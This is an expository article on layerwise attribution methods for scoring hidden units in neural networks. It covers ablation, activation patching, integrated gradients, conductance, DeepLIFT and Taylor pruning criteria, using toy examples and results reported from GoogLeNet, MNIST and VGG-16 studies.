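# Scaling layerwise attribution to find influential units in deep networks

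## What it means to score a hidden unit

Layerwise attribution is a family of methods for finding which internal parts of a neural network matter for a given output. Earlier attribution methods scored the inputs, such as each pixel's contribution to the label an image classifier gave a photograph. Layerwise attribution scores the parts between input and output, one layer at a time. Each scored part is called a unit and may be a single neuron, a filter, an attention head or a learned feature. The score measures how much the unit contributed to one chosen output number, called the metric. For a classifier, the metric might be the value the network assigns to the winning class.

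### Networks, activations and gradients

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them, and applies a nonlinear function to each sum. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. A common nonlinear function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is one weighted sum together with its nonlinearity, and its activation is its output on a particular input. Neurons between the network's input and output are called "hidden". Networks for images also have convolutional filters. A filter applies one small set of weights at every position in the image, so it produces a map of activations. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, give each filter a single score by adding up the scores over its map.

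A forward pass computes every activation in order, from input to output. A backward pass then works from the output towards the input and computes a gradient for each activation, which is the rate at which the metric would change if that activation changed slightly and all later activations updated in response. It uses the chain rule, multiplying the derivatives along each path from the activation to the output and adding up the products. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every unit in the network, so gradient methods need little compute.

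A network with one input and three hidden units is enough to show most of the difficulties:

- h1 = x
- h2 = ReLU(x − 1)
- g = ReLU(h1 − h2)
- output F = g

For the input x = 2, h1 = 2, h2 = 1 and g = 1, so the output is 1. Computing a contribution also requires a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of the input's content. For image networks, the baseline is often a black image. Here it is x = 0, where every activation and the output are 0.

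The output rose from 0 to 1 between baseline and input, yet the gradient of F with respect to x at x = 2 is 0. A small increase in x raises h1 and h2 by the same amount, and g depends only on their difference, so the output stays flat beyond x = 1. Researchers call this saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the same input and baseline with the formula 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which gives the same curve for x ≥ 0. They object that the plain gradient gives x no credit, even though x is the only thing that changed.

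The size of a unit's activation is also an unreliable measure of its influence. Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that a ReLU never produces a negative activation, although its influence on the output can be negative. For example, h2 has an activation of 1 but lowers the output.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the large networks that researchers now want to explain are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Each layer then adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum of the embedding and all earlier layers' outputs the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the last position into logits, one raw score for each possible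 next token, and these determine the probabilities.

An attention layer moves information between positions through several heads that work in parallel. At every position, each head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream. It takes the dot products of the current position's query with the keys at this and earlier positions, and the softmax function turns the results into weights that add up to 1. The head then averages the value vectors with these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that heads are independent and that their outputs are added together. A researcher can therefore overwrite one head's output and leave the neighbouring heads alone. Researchers can also score a head's queries, keys and values separately.

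An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer follows the attention layer and processes each position separately. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for finding and changing the parts of language models, describes an MLP neuron by two sets of weights. The first determines how strongly the neuron activates in response to the stream, and the second determines what it writes back. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so some researchers train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses the activations as a larger set of learned features, and then score the features.

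Indirect object identification (IOI) is a small language task that recurs in this literature. Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), using GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. The prompt is an unfinished sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". One rule that solves the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. The usual metric is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which is positive when the model prefers the right name.

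### Replacing a unit

To measure a unit's contribution directly, a researcher records the metric on the original input, replaces the unit's activation with another value, recomputes everything after it, and records the metric again. The contribution is the original metric minus the new one, so a positive score means the metric was higher with the original activation than with the replacement. Some papers subtract in the opposite order, so their signs need to be flipped before scores are compared.

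Such a replacement is called ablation when its purpose is to disable the unit. Types of ablation differ in the replacement value they use.

*Zero ablation* sets the activation to 0. Wang and colleagues object that 0 is arbitrary, since later units may rely on the average activation as a built-in constant. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats this objection but uses zero ablation for its main experiments.

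*Mean ablation* replaces the unit's activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes whatever varies within that set and keeps whatever is constant, so what the ablation removes depends on the choice of set.

*Replacement ablation*, often called resample ablation, uses the activation that the unit has on another input.

In the toy network, zero ablation and replacement from the baseline are the same, because every activation at x = 0 is 0. Overwriting h1 with 0 gives g = ReLU(0 − 1) = 0, so h1 contributes 1 − 0 = 1. Overwriting h2 with 0 gives g = ReLU(2 − 0) = 2, so h2 contributes 1 − 2 = −1. Mean ablation over the two inputs 0 and 2 would replace h2 with 0.5, raising the output to 1.5 and giving h2 a score of −0.5. Both scores for h2 are correct, but they measure departures from different reference points.

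The intact network never outputs more than 1, though, whatever the input. The patched network outputs 2 because it combines h1 = 2 with h2 = 0, and no x yields that pair. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two effects of ablation. One is deletion, the loss of information that the unit carried. The other, which they call spoofing, is the insertion of misleading information. The new value may make the network treat the input as a different one, or may clash with the remaining activations in a way that never occurred in training. They want importance to measure only deletion, so they replace the unit with the constant that does the least damage on average.

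Activation patching is a more controlled form of replacement. It needs a clean prompt, which shows the behaviour, and a contrast prompt, which matches it except in one respect. In IOI, the contrast might be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is now "John". For attention heads the procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the model on the contrast prompt and store the output of every head.
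2. Run it on the clean prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, overwrite one head's output with the stored value, let the later layers recompute, and record the new logit difference.
4. Repeat step 3 for each remaining head.

The contrast prompt determines what the scores measure. The one above keeps both names and their places in the first clause, so a high-scoring head depends on which name occurs twice. Wang and colleagues used a broader contrast with three unrelated names, which leaves the grammar intact but removes any single plausible answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds parts that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the original prompt finds parts that deal with the language. Neither would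 pick out a unit that responds only to the sentence being about a location, since that does not change. Someone has to write these prompt pairs, which should line up almost token for token, and Li and Janson doubt that suitable pairs exist for more general behaviours.

Patching can also run in the other direction. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, start from the contrast prompt and restore one clean activation at a time. This is a different measurement from removal, which gave scores of 1 and −1 for h1 and h2 in the toy network. Starting from x = 0, inserting h1 = 2 raises the output by 2, while inserting h2 = 1 has no effect because g is already at its floor. Unless a source states otherwise, activation patching here means removal, in which contrast values are inserted into the clean run.

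### The first-order estimate

Patching needs a separate forward pass for every unit, and a gradient can stand in for all of them. The first-order estimate of a unit's contribution is

(activation on the original input − replacement activation) × gradient of the metric with respect to the activation,

where the gradient comes from the original input. For a head, whose output is a vector, the product is a dot product. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the idea in plain words: a neuron scores high if its activation differs between the two inputs and the prediction is sensitive to that difference. Applied to every unit in place of activation patching, the estimate goes by the name of attribution patching.

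The formula is the first term of a Taylor expansion, which treats the rest of the network as a straight line through the current activation. Zhang and colleagues note that the error is of the order of the change squared, which is reassuring only when the change is small and the function smooth. A contrast prompt can move an activation a long way, and a ReLU has a corner. The toy network shows both a correct and an incorrect estimate:

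| | x | h1 | h2 | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value at the input x = 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Value at the baseline x = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient of F at x = 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| First-order estimate | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Exact replacement | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The estimate is right for h2, because the output rises linearly from 1 to 2 as h2 falls from 1 to 0. For h1, it is twice the true value. As h1 falls from 2 with h2 held at 1, the output falls by the same amount until h1 reaches 1, then stays at 0. The linear extrapolation continues to −1, which a ReLU cannot output. For the input x, the estimate is 0 and misses the effect entirely.

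For N units and one pair of prompts, activation patching takes N + 2 forward passes, one per unit plus the two unmodified runs. Zero ablation takes N + 1, and mean ablation adds the passes needed to compute the means. The first-order estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass, whatever N is. Averaging over many prompt pairs multiplies all of these counts except the passes needed to compute the means.

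### Why depth makes the problem harder

Patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on one pair of prompts takes only 146 forward passes. The count grows quickly with finer units and larger models. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. Each neuron counts as one node per token position. At one forward pass per second, patching every node for a single prompt pair would take about 85 years.

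The first-order estimate becomes less reliable as the distance to the output grows. In the table, x, h1 and g sit at three different depths, and exact replacement gives each a score of 1. The first-order estimates are 0, 2 and 1, so the ranking they produce is entirely due to error. Nothing nonlinear lies between g and the output, whereas a change in h1 has to pass through a ReLU. In GPT-3, which has 96 layers, a change in an early head can pass through the attention and MLP blocks of nearly all of them. It also reaches the output by many routes, directly along the residual stream and indirectly through every later layer that reads from it, and these effects can reinforce or cancel. Li and Janson regard gradient scores as inherently local for this reason, meaning that averaging them over many inputs does not show what happens far from the activations at which the gradients were taken.

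A unit's activation and gradient also depend on its scale. Suppose the toy network stored h1 as 10x and divided by 10 on the way into g. The output would be the same for every input, but at x = 2 the activation of h1 would be 20 and its gradient 0.1. Ranking units by activation alone, or by gradient alone, would therefore give a new ranking for an identical function. The first-order estimate would stay at 2 because it multiplies a change in activation by a gradient.

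Scores are still hard to compare across layers. If the scores in each layer add up to the same total, the average score in a layer with 10,000 units is one hundredth of that in a layer with 100, so units in the larger layer tend to look less important whether or not the network could do without them. Adding scores across layers also counts the same effect more than once. For example, the estimates for h1 and h2 sum to 1 and the estimate for g is 1, so adding all three gives 2, although the output rose by only 1.

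### Three questions behind one number

Papers speak of the "importance" of a unit, and the word covers at least three questions with different answers.

A score can measure the share of the output that passes through a unit. Within one layer, these scores should add up to the change in output between baseline and input, a property called completeness. Integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from baseline to input, satisfy this by construction. In the toy network, 2 for h1 and −1 for h2 are consistent shares because they add up to the total change of 1. The first-order estimate for h1 is therefore acceptable as a share, although it was wrong as a prediction of replacement. The exact replacement scores, 1 and −1, add up to 0, so they cannot be shares of that change. Relevance propagation also computes shares, passing the output score back from layer to layer in a way designed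 to preserve the total.

**What changes if this unit alone is replaced?** Activation patching answers this by definition, for the chosen replacement and the prompts tested. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a part C that works if either A or B is intact. Replacing A or B alone does nothing, because the other still carries the signal, so both score zero even though replacing them together would break the behaviour. Real transformers contain this kind of redundancy, such as backup heads that take over when the usual ones are disabled. If C instead needs both A and B, replacing either one breaks the behaviour, and each gets credit for the whole effect. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that when an intervention changes a behaviour, it shows that intervening there has an effect under the tested conditions,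 not that the researcher has found *the* mechanism.

**Does a chosen set of units suffice?** This question is about a circuit, a subset of units that is supposed to carry out the behaviour. Wang and colleagues test a circuit by knocking out everything outside it and checking whether what remains still performs the task, which they call faithfulness. (They use "completeness" for a different property, that the circuit contains every unit the model uses for the task.) High individual scores do not guarantee a good circuit. In the toy network, h1 scores higher than h2, the other unit in its layer, under either method. But if we keep h1 and set h2 to its baseline value, the output is 2 instead of the full network's 1. The circuit needs h2, despite its negative score, to bring the output down to 1.

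Once the replacement values are stored, testing one set of units takes a single forward pass per prompt, but there are too many sets to test them all. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10^43 subsets. In practice, researchers rank the units by a score based on one of the other two questions, keep the top-scoring units, and then test that set.

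## Conductance in an image classifier

Conductance divides a network's output among the hidden units of one layer. It builds on integrated gradients, which score the network's inputs. Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced conductance in 2018 and tested it on GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014. Their experiments are now dated and faster code has replaced theirs, but their definition is still used.

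### Integrated gradients

In the toy network, the plain gradient missed the effect of x because the output is flat at x = 2. Sundararajan and colleagues avoid this by averaging the gradient over the whole straight line from baseline to input. Let x′ be the baseline and let α run from 0 to 1, so that the point x′ + α(x − x′) travels from the baseline to the input. The integrated gradient of input i is

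IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ) dα,

where ∂F/∂xᵢ is the gradient of the output F with respect to input i at the current point on the line. In the toy network this gradient is 1 until x reaches 1, and 0 from there to 2. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the change in x, which is 2, gives a score of 1.

That is the whole rise in the output, as completeness requires. Completeness also holds in general. As α grows, each input changes at the rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so by the chain rule the output changes at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives F(x) − F(x′). Integrating it term by term gives the sum of the integrated gradients, so that sum equals F(x) − F(x′).

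In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral. The scores also depend on the baseline. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) points out that with a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero, even if it is part of the object being classified, such as a blackbird.

### From pixels to hidden units

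Take one hidden layer with units y₁, y₂ and so on. The chain rule splits the gradient for input i into one term per unit:

∂F/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂F/∂yⱼ) × (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ).

Putting a single term of this sum into the formula for IGᵢ gives the part of input i's score that flows through unit j. Adding up over the inputs gives the unit's conductance:

Cond(yⱼ) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂yⱼ) × (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) dα.

Completeness within the layer follows from adding up the conductances of all the units. The terms recombine into ∂F/∂xᵢ, so the total is the sum of the integrated gradients, which equals F(x) − F(x′). The proof requires every path from input to output to pass through the layer. The attention heads in one layer of a transformer do not meet this condition, because the residual stream also carries information past them.

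In the toy network, the gradient with respect to h1 is 1 all along the path and h1 rises by 2, so its conductance is 2. The gradient with respect to h2 is −1 and h2 rises by 1, so its conductance is −1. For g, the gradient and the rise are both 1, so its conductance is 1. As with the first-order estimates, the scores sum to 1 in each layer and to 2 over both layers, so conductance divides the change in the output among the units within a layer but not across layers. Dhamdhere and colleagues studied nine layers of GoogLeNet, so the scores of all the filters in those layers add up to nine times the change in the output.

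Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with three other scores: the activation itself, gradient × activation (the first-order estimate with 0 as the replacement value), and internal influence, which Leino, Sen and colleagues had proposed a few months earlier in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018). Internal influence is the average gradient of the output with respect to a unit, over whatever distribution of inputs the researcher wants to explain. If the distribution is a single image, this is the plain gradient, and if it is all pictures of cats, the average describes the class. Dhamdhere and colleagues used the points on the line from baseline to input as the distribution.

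Internal influence does not account for how much a unit's value changes. Suppose a unit computes y = −x and the output is y. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1, so the unit's conductance is −1, but its internal influence is +1. Dhamdhere and colleagues call the +1 undesirable, though it correctly describes sensitivity, since raising y would raise the output. Leino and colleagues defend internal influence by distinguishing influence, which measures how sensitive the output is to a unit, from attribution, which measures how much of the output belongs to it. They see no reason to require completeness of influence, and add that some accepted measures of a player's power in cooperative game theory also lack it.

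### Ablating GoogLeNet's filters

The study used a GoogLeNet trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. Its nine layers contained 5,484 filters. For each of 100 validation images, Dhamdhere and colleagues ablated the ten filters with the highest conductance one at a time and recorded how much the winning label's score before the final softmax dropped. To ablate a filter, they set its bias to minus infinity, which forces the output of its ReLU to 0. They repeated the process for the other three importance scores and computed the Pearson correlation between each importance score and the measured drops. A second study did the same for the 256 filters of a small network that classifies the sentiment of text, using 100 inputs.

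| Score | Correlation with ablation, GoogLeNet | Correlation with ablation, sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

The figure for internal influence is negative because the score leaves out the numbers that represent words in the sentiment network. Those numbers are mostly negative, so omitting them flips signs. For GoogLeNet, the description suggests that each score was tested on its own top ten filters. If so, the four correlations are based on four different sets of filters. The correlations also cannot show whether a score ranked an important filter low.

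The number of ablations needed to change the predicted label is easier to interpret. Removing filters in order of conductance changed the label after 3.7 ablations on average and 16 at most. Removing the top ten filters by conductance was enough for 97 of the 100 images, compared with five for the top ten by internal influence. Dhamdhere and colleagues did not report the same count for gradient × activation, which would have been the most informative comparison.

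Internal influence did much better in its inventors' test. Leino and colleagues took a layer of 4,096 neurons in VGG16, another image classifier, kept the neurons with the strongest positive and negative influence on a class, and set the rest to 0. Recall, the share of a class's images that the network recognises, rose from 0.14 to 0.71 for chainsaws and from 0.65 to 0.95 for pelicans, with no false positives. Choosing neurons by activation instead gave recalls of 0.21 and 0.79. These are best cases, because they tried keeping many different numbers of neurons and reported the best results. They also ranked neurons within only one layer. Differences of scale between units, which don't affect conductance, probably matter less there than among filters from nine layers.

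### Is the 0.92 an artefact?

Gradient × activation predicted the ablation results better than conductance did in both networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues discount this, arguing that ablating filters one by one is much like computing a discrete gradient, so the test artificially favours a gradient-based score.

Gradient × activation is similar to this ablation because it is the first-order estimate of the ablation's effect. The two differ where the function is nonlinear, as in the paper's examples against gradient × activation. In one example, a unit y = 2x feeds an output min(y, 1), and x is 1. (The paper prints max, but the example only works with min.) The output is saturated, so gradient × activation is 0. Conductance is 1, and so is the effect of ablation, since setting y to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. In the opposite case, a unit y = x feeds max(y − 1, 0) at x = 1.1. Conductance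 and ablation both give 0.1, while gradient × activation gives 1.1.

An ablation test can therefore expose both faults, and in these networks it showed little of either. The 0.92 is thus a result about GoogLeNet, where a linear approximation predicted the effect of removing a tested filter well. Part of the gap may also come from different reference points, since conductance measures changes from a black image, on which some filters may still be active, while ablation and gradient × activation both use an activation of 0.

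Conductance is therefore the weaker predictor of single ablations here, so the argument for it has to rest on how consistently it divides up the output. Dhamdhere and colleagues dropped the ablation study from the version they published at ICLR in 2019 and based their argument on axioms and feature selection.

### Choosing filters for a small classifier

In the feature-selection study, Dhamdhere and colleagues tested whether filters with high scores on some images of a class help to recognise other images of that class. They used four sets of five ImageNet labels: one of dog species, one of water vessels and two random sets. Each label had about 50 images, 30 for training and 20 for evaluation. For each scoring method, they summed every filter's scores over a label's training images, kept the filters with the highest totals for any label, and trained a linear classifier on those filters alone.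 The table gives the classifier's accuracy over all four sets, in percent. Guessing would give 20.

| Score used to choose filters | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 68.85 | 81.58 | 85.99 | 87.79 |
| Gradient × activation | 56.94 | 76.01 | 79.74 | 84.39 |
| Internal influence | 48.50 | 62.23 | 71.37 | 72.50 |
| Activation | 46.52 | 48.51 | 55.81 | 60.45 |

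Conductance led by 12 points with five filters and by about 3 with twenty. The 2019 version adds a text task, sorting questions by the type of answer they call for, with 566 evaluation examples. Conductance also led on this task. With five filters it scored 86.58%, compared with 80.58% for internal influence, but with ten its lead over gradient × activation was only about 1 point.

This evidence concerns a different property from the one ablation measures. A linear classifier can use a filter that carries information about a class even if the network's own decision doesn't depend on that filter. The study supports conductance as a way to find informative filters, but leaves open whether the original network relies on them.

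### Removing the sum over inputs

The ablation study stopped at 100 images because computing conductance in TensorFlow "didn't scale very well". Lundstrom and colleagues suspect that the slowness comes from the number of backward passes required. The formula contains ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ for every pair of unit and input, and each backward pass handles only one unit's activation, so a layer with thousands of units needs thousands of passes at every point on the line.

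Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed within months that the sum over inputs is unnecessary:

1. On the straight line, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is the rate at which input i changes with α. Write it as dxᵢ/dα.
2. Move the sum over inputs inside the integral. The factor ∂F/∂yⱼ is the same for every input, so it comes out of the sum, leaving ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂yⱼ) × [Σᵢ (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) × (dxᵢ/dα)] dα.
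3. By the chain rule, the bracket is dyⱼ/dα, the rate at which the unit's own activation changes along the line.
4. What remains is Cond(yⱼ) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂yⱼ) × (dyⱼ/dα) dα.

As the input moves in a straight line, the layer's activations trace a path of their own, usually a curved one, and conductance is the gradient accumulated along that path. Shrikumar and colleagues call this form Neuron Integrated Gradients. To compute it, divide the line into n steps with points x⁽⁰⁾ = x′, x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ⁿ⁾ = x, and write yⱼ(x⁽ᵏ⁾) for the unit's activation at point k. The Riemann sum is

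Cond(yⱼ) ≈ Σₖ₌₁ⁿ (∂F/∂yⱼ at x⁽ᵏ⁾) × [yⱼ(x⁽ᵏ⁾) − yⱼ(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾)].

With 50 steps, computing conductance takes 51 forward and 50 backward passes per image and covers every layer at once, whereas ablating each of GoogLeNet's 5,484 filters would take 5,485 forward passes.

With n = 1, the sum is the first-order estimate, with the baseline's activation as the replacement value. In the saturated example, where y = 2x and the output is min(y, 1), the exact value is 1, while one step gives 0 and five steps give 0.8.

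The shortcut no longer shows which pixels a unit's score came from, which Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a significant disadvantage for interpretation. Lundstrom and colleagues recover part of this information by slightly changing only the pixels in a chosen patch at each step and recording how every unit's activation responds. In their example, a photograph of two traffic lights, the patch surrounds the light on the right. Setting the top 1% of units for that patch to 0 in one convolutional layer moved the network's integrated gradients to the light on the left, and its confidence rose from 0.9809 to 0.9958. Removing the top 1% of units ranked by ordinary conductance scattered the integrated gradients and lowered the confidence to 0.9391.

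### DeepLIFT and the test on MNIST

DeepLIFT is an older method that also compares the input with a baseline but needs no integral. It computes scores in a single backward pass from the output. At each nonlinearity, its Rescale rule replaces the derivative with the change in the function's output between baseline and input, divided by the change in what goes into it. In the toy network, the quantity inside the ReLU of h2 rises from −1 to 1 while h2 rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio is ½. The multiplier for x is 1 − ½ = ½, and multiplying it by the change of 2 in x gives the correct score of 1. A second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative changes separately.

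Using ratios can produce different scores for two networks that compute the same function. The 2019 paper by Dhamdhere and colleagues gives an example in which a network multiplies two hidden units, y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂, and both inputs go from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT gives each unit ½. Replacing the second unit with two that each compute √x₂ leaves the product unchanged, but DeepLIFT then gives all three units ⅓. The first unit's DeepLIFT score therefore drops by a third, while its conductance stays at ½.

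Shrikumar and colleagues compared the methods on a classifier for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a black image as the baseline. Their metric was the top class's pre-softmax score minus the mean pre-softmax score over all classes. In each of two convolutional layers, they took the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from the baseline and set them all to their baseline values at once. They calculated a method's error as the absolute difference between the resulting change in the metric and the sum of those neurons' attribution scores.

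| Method | Mean error, first layer | Mean error, second layer | Runtime in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | 457.90 | 255.54 | 564.1 |
| Neuron Integrated Gradients, 100 steps | 458.55 | 255.71 | 1,082.6 |
| Gradient × difference from baseline | 457.30 | 255.33 | 13.8 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale only | 454.39 | 255.14 | 13.7 |
| DeepLIFT, default settings | 422.16 | 145.74 | 15.3 |

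A hundred steps did no better than a single gradient and took 79 times as long, although Shrikumar and colleagues say better batching would narrow the gap in time. They warn against generalising from the single gradient's good result, because saturation can make it inaccurate elsewhere. DeepLIFT's default settings, which apply RevealCancel in the fully connected layers, cut the error by 8% in the first layer and 43% in the second. Completeness guarantees a correct total only when the whole layer is returned to baseline, not when a tenth of it is. The exact integral gave no advantage on this network.

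### What the axioms guarantee for hidden units

The 2019 paper argues for conductance from four axioms. The first three are that scores should be linear in the upper part of the network, a unit that doesn't affect the output should get zero, and each layer's scores should add up to the total change in the output. Only path methods, which accumulate gradients along a path through the layer's activations, and weighted averages of them satisfy these three. The fourth axiom, partition consistency, applies when the inputs and the layer's units can be split into matching groups, with each group of units depending only on its own group of inputs. Each group of units must then get the same total score as its matching inputs.

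The fourth axiom rules out the simplest alternative to conductance, which integrates gradients along a straight line from the layer's baseline activations to its final ones. Take y₁ = x₁², y₂ = x₂ and the output √y₁ × y₂, which equals x₁x₂. When both inputs go from 0 to 1, integrated gradients assign each of them ½, so y₁, which depends only on x₁, should also get ½. The straight line through the hidden layer gives it ⅓. (The paper drops a factor of ½ and says ⅔, but either value violates the axiom.) Conductance gives ½ because it follows the path the hidden activations take as the inputs change. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that these axioms do not make conductance the only choice.

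Lundstrom and colleagues found a gap in the claims for integrated gradients itself. Sundararajan and colleagues had used a cost-sharing theorem from economics to conclude that only path methods satisfy their axioms. That theorem assumes that more demand never lowers the cost and that nobody's share is negative. A network's output can fall as well as rise, so negative scores have to be allowed, and then methods whose paths double back also satisfy the axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim for the usual, monotone paths by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no input gets a negative score if moving any input from its baseline value towards its actual value never lowers the output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) later gave four sets of axioms that single out integrated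 gradients within a class of methods.

The repair does not work for hidden units. The inputs move steadily from baseline to input, but a hidden unit's activation may rise and then fall, so the path that conductance follows need not be monotone, as Lundstrom and colleagues observe. For example, let x go from 0 to 1, let y₂ = x, let y₁ rise linearly from 0 to 1 at the halfway point and fall linearly back to 0, and let the output be y₁ × y₂. The conductance of y₁ is −0.5 and that of y₂ is 0.5, which add up to the change in the output, 0. Yet y₁ has the same activation on the input as on the baseline, so activation patching, which replaces one value with the other, would give it exactly 0.

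Lundstrom and colleagues nevertheless found average conductance useful for ranking units within a layer of ResNet-152, a deeper image classifier. In an early convolutional layer, accuracy collapsed quickly when they set the highest-ranked units to 0 first, and it held up better when they started with the lowest-ranked units than when they used a random order. The order made little difference in the second-to-last layer, which they attribute to importance being spread evenly there. They compared the ranking only with random order, so the experiment does not show whether a score that takes less compute would have worked as well.

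### Current software

*Model Interpretability for PyTorch* documents version 0.9.0 of Captum, an open-source library that computes most of these scores. In the source code, the LayerConductance class follows the approach of Shrikumar and colleagues, multiplying gradients by differences between successive activations, with 50 steps by default. It can also return the gap between the sum of the scores and the true change in the output, which shows whether 50 steps were enough. In the library's worked example, the scores for one input sum to −3.09 and the true change is −3.15, an error of 2%.

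A separate class, NeuronConductance, breaks down a single neuron's conductance by input. LayerIntegratedGradients is a different method despite its similar name. It multiplies by the overall difference between the layer's activations on the input and on the baseline, so it corresponds to the straight line that partition consistency rules out. The library also includes internal influence and DeepLIFT, but its DeepLIFT supports only the Rescale rule, so it cannot reproduce the default settings that had the lowest error on MNIST.

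## Ranking units across layers in order to prune them

Pruning makes a network smaller by removing its least important units. Removing 2,000 filters from a deep network requires deciding whether the weakest filter in layer 2 matters less than the weakest in layer 12, so scores must be comparable across layers. Conductance is a poor fit because each layer's scores add up to the same total, however many units the layer has. Pruning methods instead estimate how much removing a unit would change the loss, the measure of prediction error that training minimises.

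### The Taylor criterion

Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, removed whole filters from image classifiers. Their reference standard, which they call the oracle, is the change in training loss from zero-ablating each filter in turn. VGG-16 has 4,224 filters, and their effects change after each removal, so the researchers derived a substitute that needs less computation. C(h) denotes the loss as a function of one activation h, with everything else fixed.

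1. The quantity to estimate is |C(0) − C(h)|.
2. A first-degree Taylor polynomial around the current value of h gives C(0) ≈ C(h) − h × ∂C/∂h.
3. Subtracting C(h) leaves |h × ∂C/∂h|.

This is the size of the first-order estimate, with 0 as the replacement value and the loss as the metric. A filter produces a map with M positions, so they average the product over the positions before taking the absolute value, and then average over training examples:

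score = mean over examples of |(1/M) Σₘ hₘ × ∂C/∂hₘ|.

Without the absolute value, the score would be almost useless, because at the end of training the gradient averages roughly 0 over the data and the signed products cancel. Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1990, drops the first-order term for this reason and relies on second derivatives, which take more compute. The absolute value preserves the size of the fluctuations. If the products are normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation σ, their mean absolute value is about 0.8σ.

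### Scores on different scales

Molchanov and colleagues compared the criterion's ranking with the oracle's on a VGG-16 fine-tuned to recognise 200 bird species. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.73 within single layers but was only 0.14 over all layers together.

One cause of this gap is that the criterion takes the mean of the products over a filter's map, while removing the filter changes the loss by roughly their sum. On a standard 224 × 224 image, a map has 50,176 positions in VGG-16's first layer and 196 in its last convolutional layer, so the same effect on the loss gives a score 256 times smaller in the first layer than in the last.

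They divided each score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores in its layer. For example, suppose a network's layer A has large maps and small activations, while its layer B has small maps and large activations. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that every position in a map has the same activation and gradient, and that the loss is linear in each filter's output.

| Filter | Positions | Activation | Gradient | Raw score | Normalised score | Effect of removal |
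|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 100 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 8 |
| A2 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 1 |
| B1 | 4 | 20 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 4 |
| B2 | 4 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 2 |

Pruning by raw score would remove A2 first and then A1, even though A1 is the most important of the four filters. The normalised scores rank the filters correctly. The error in the raw scores comes from averaging over maps of different sizes. The larger activations in layer B do not cause it by themselves, since activation × gradient does not depend on a unit's scale.

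Normalisation is also flawed, because it assumes that all layers matter equally. If layer B's gradients were all ten times smaller, removing B1 or B2 would change the loss by only 0.4 or 0.2, yet their normalised scores would stay the same. A2 would still be pruned first, although it would now matter more than either of them.

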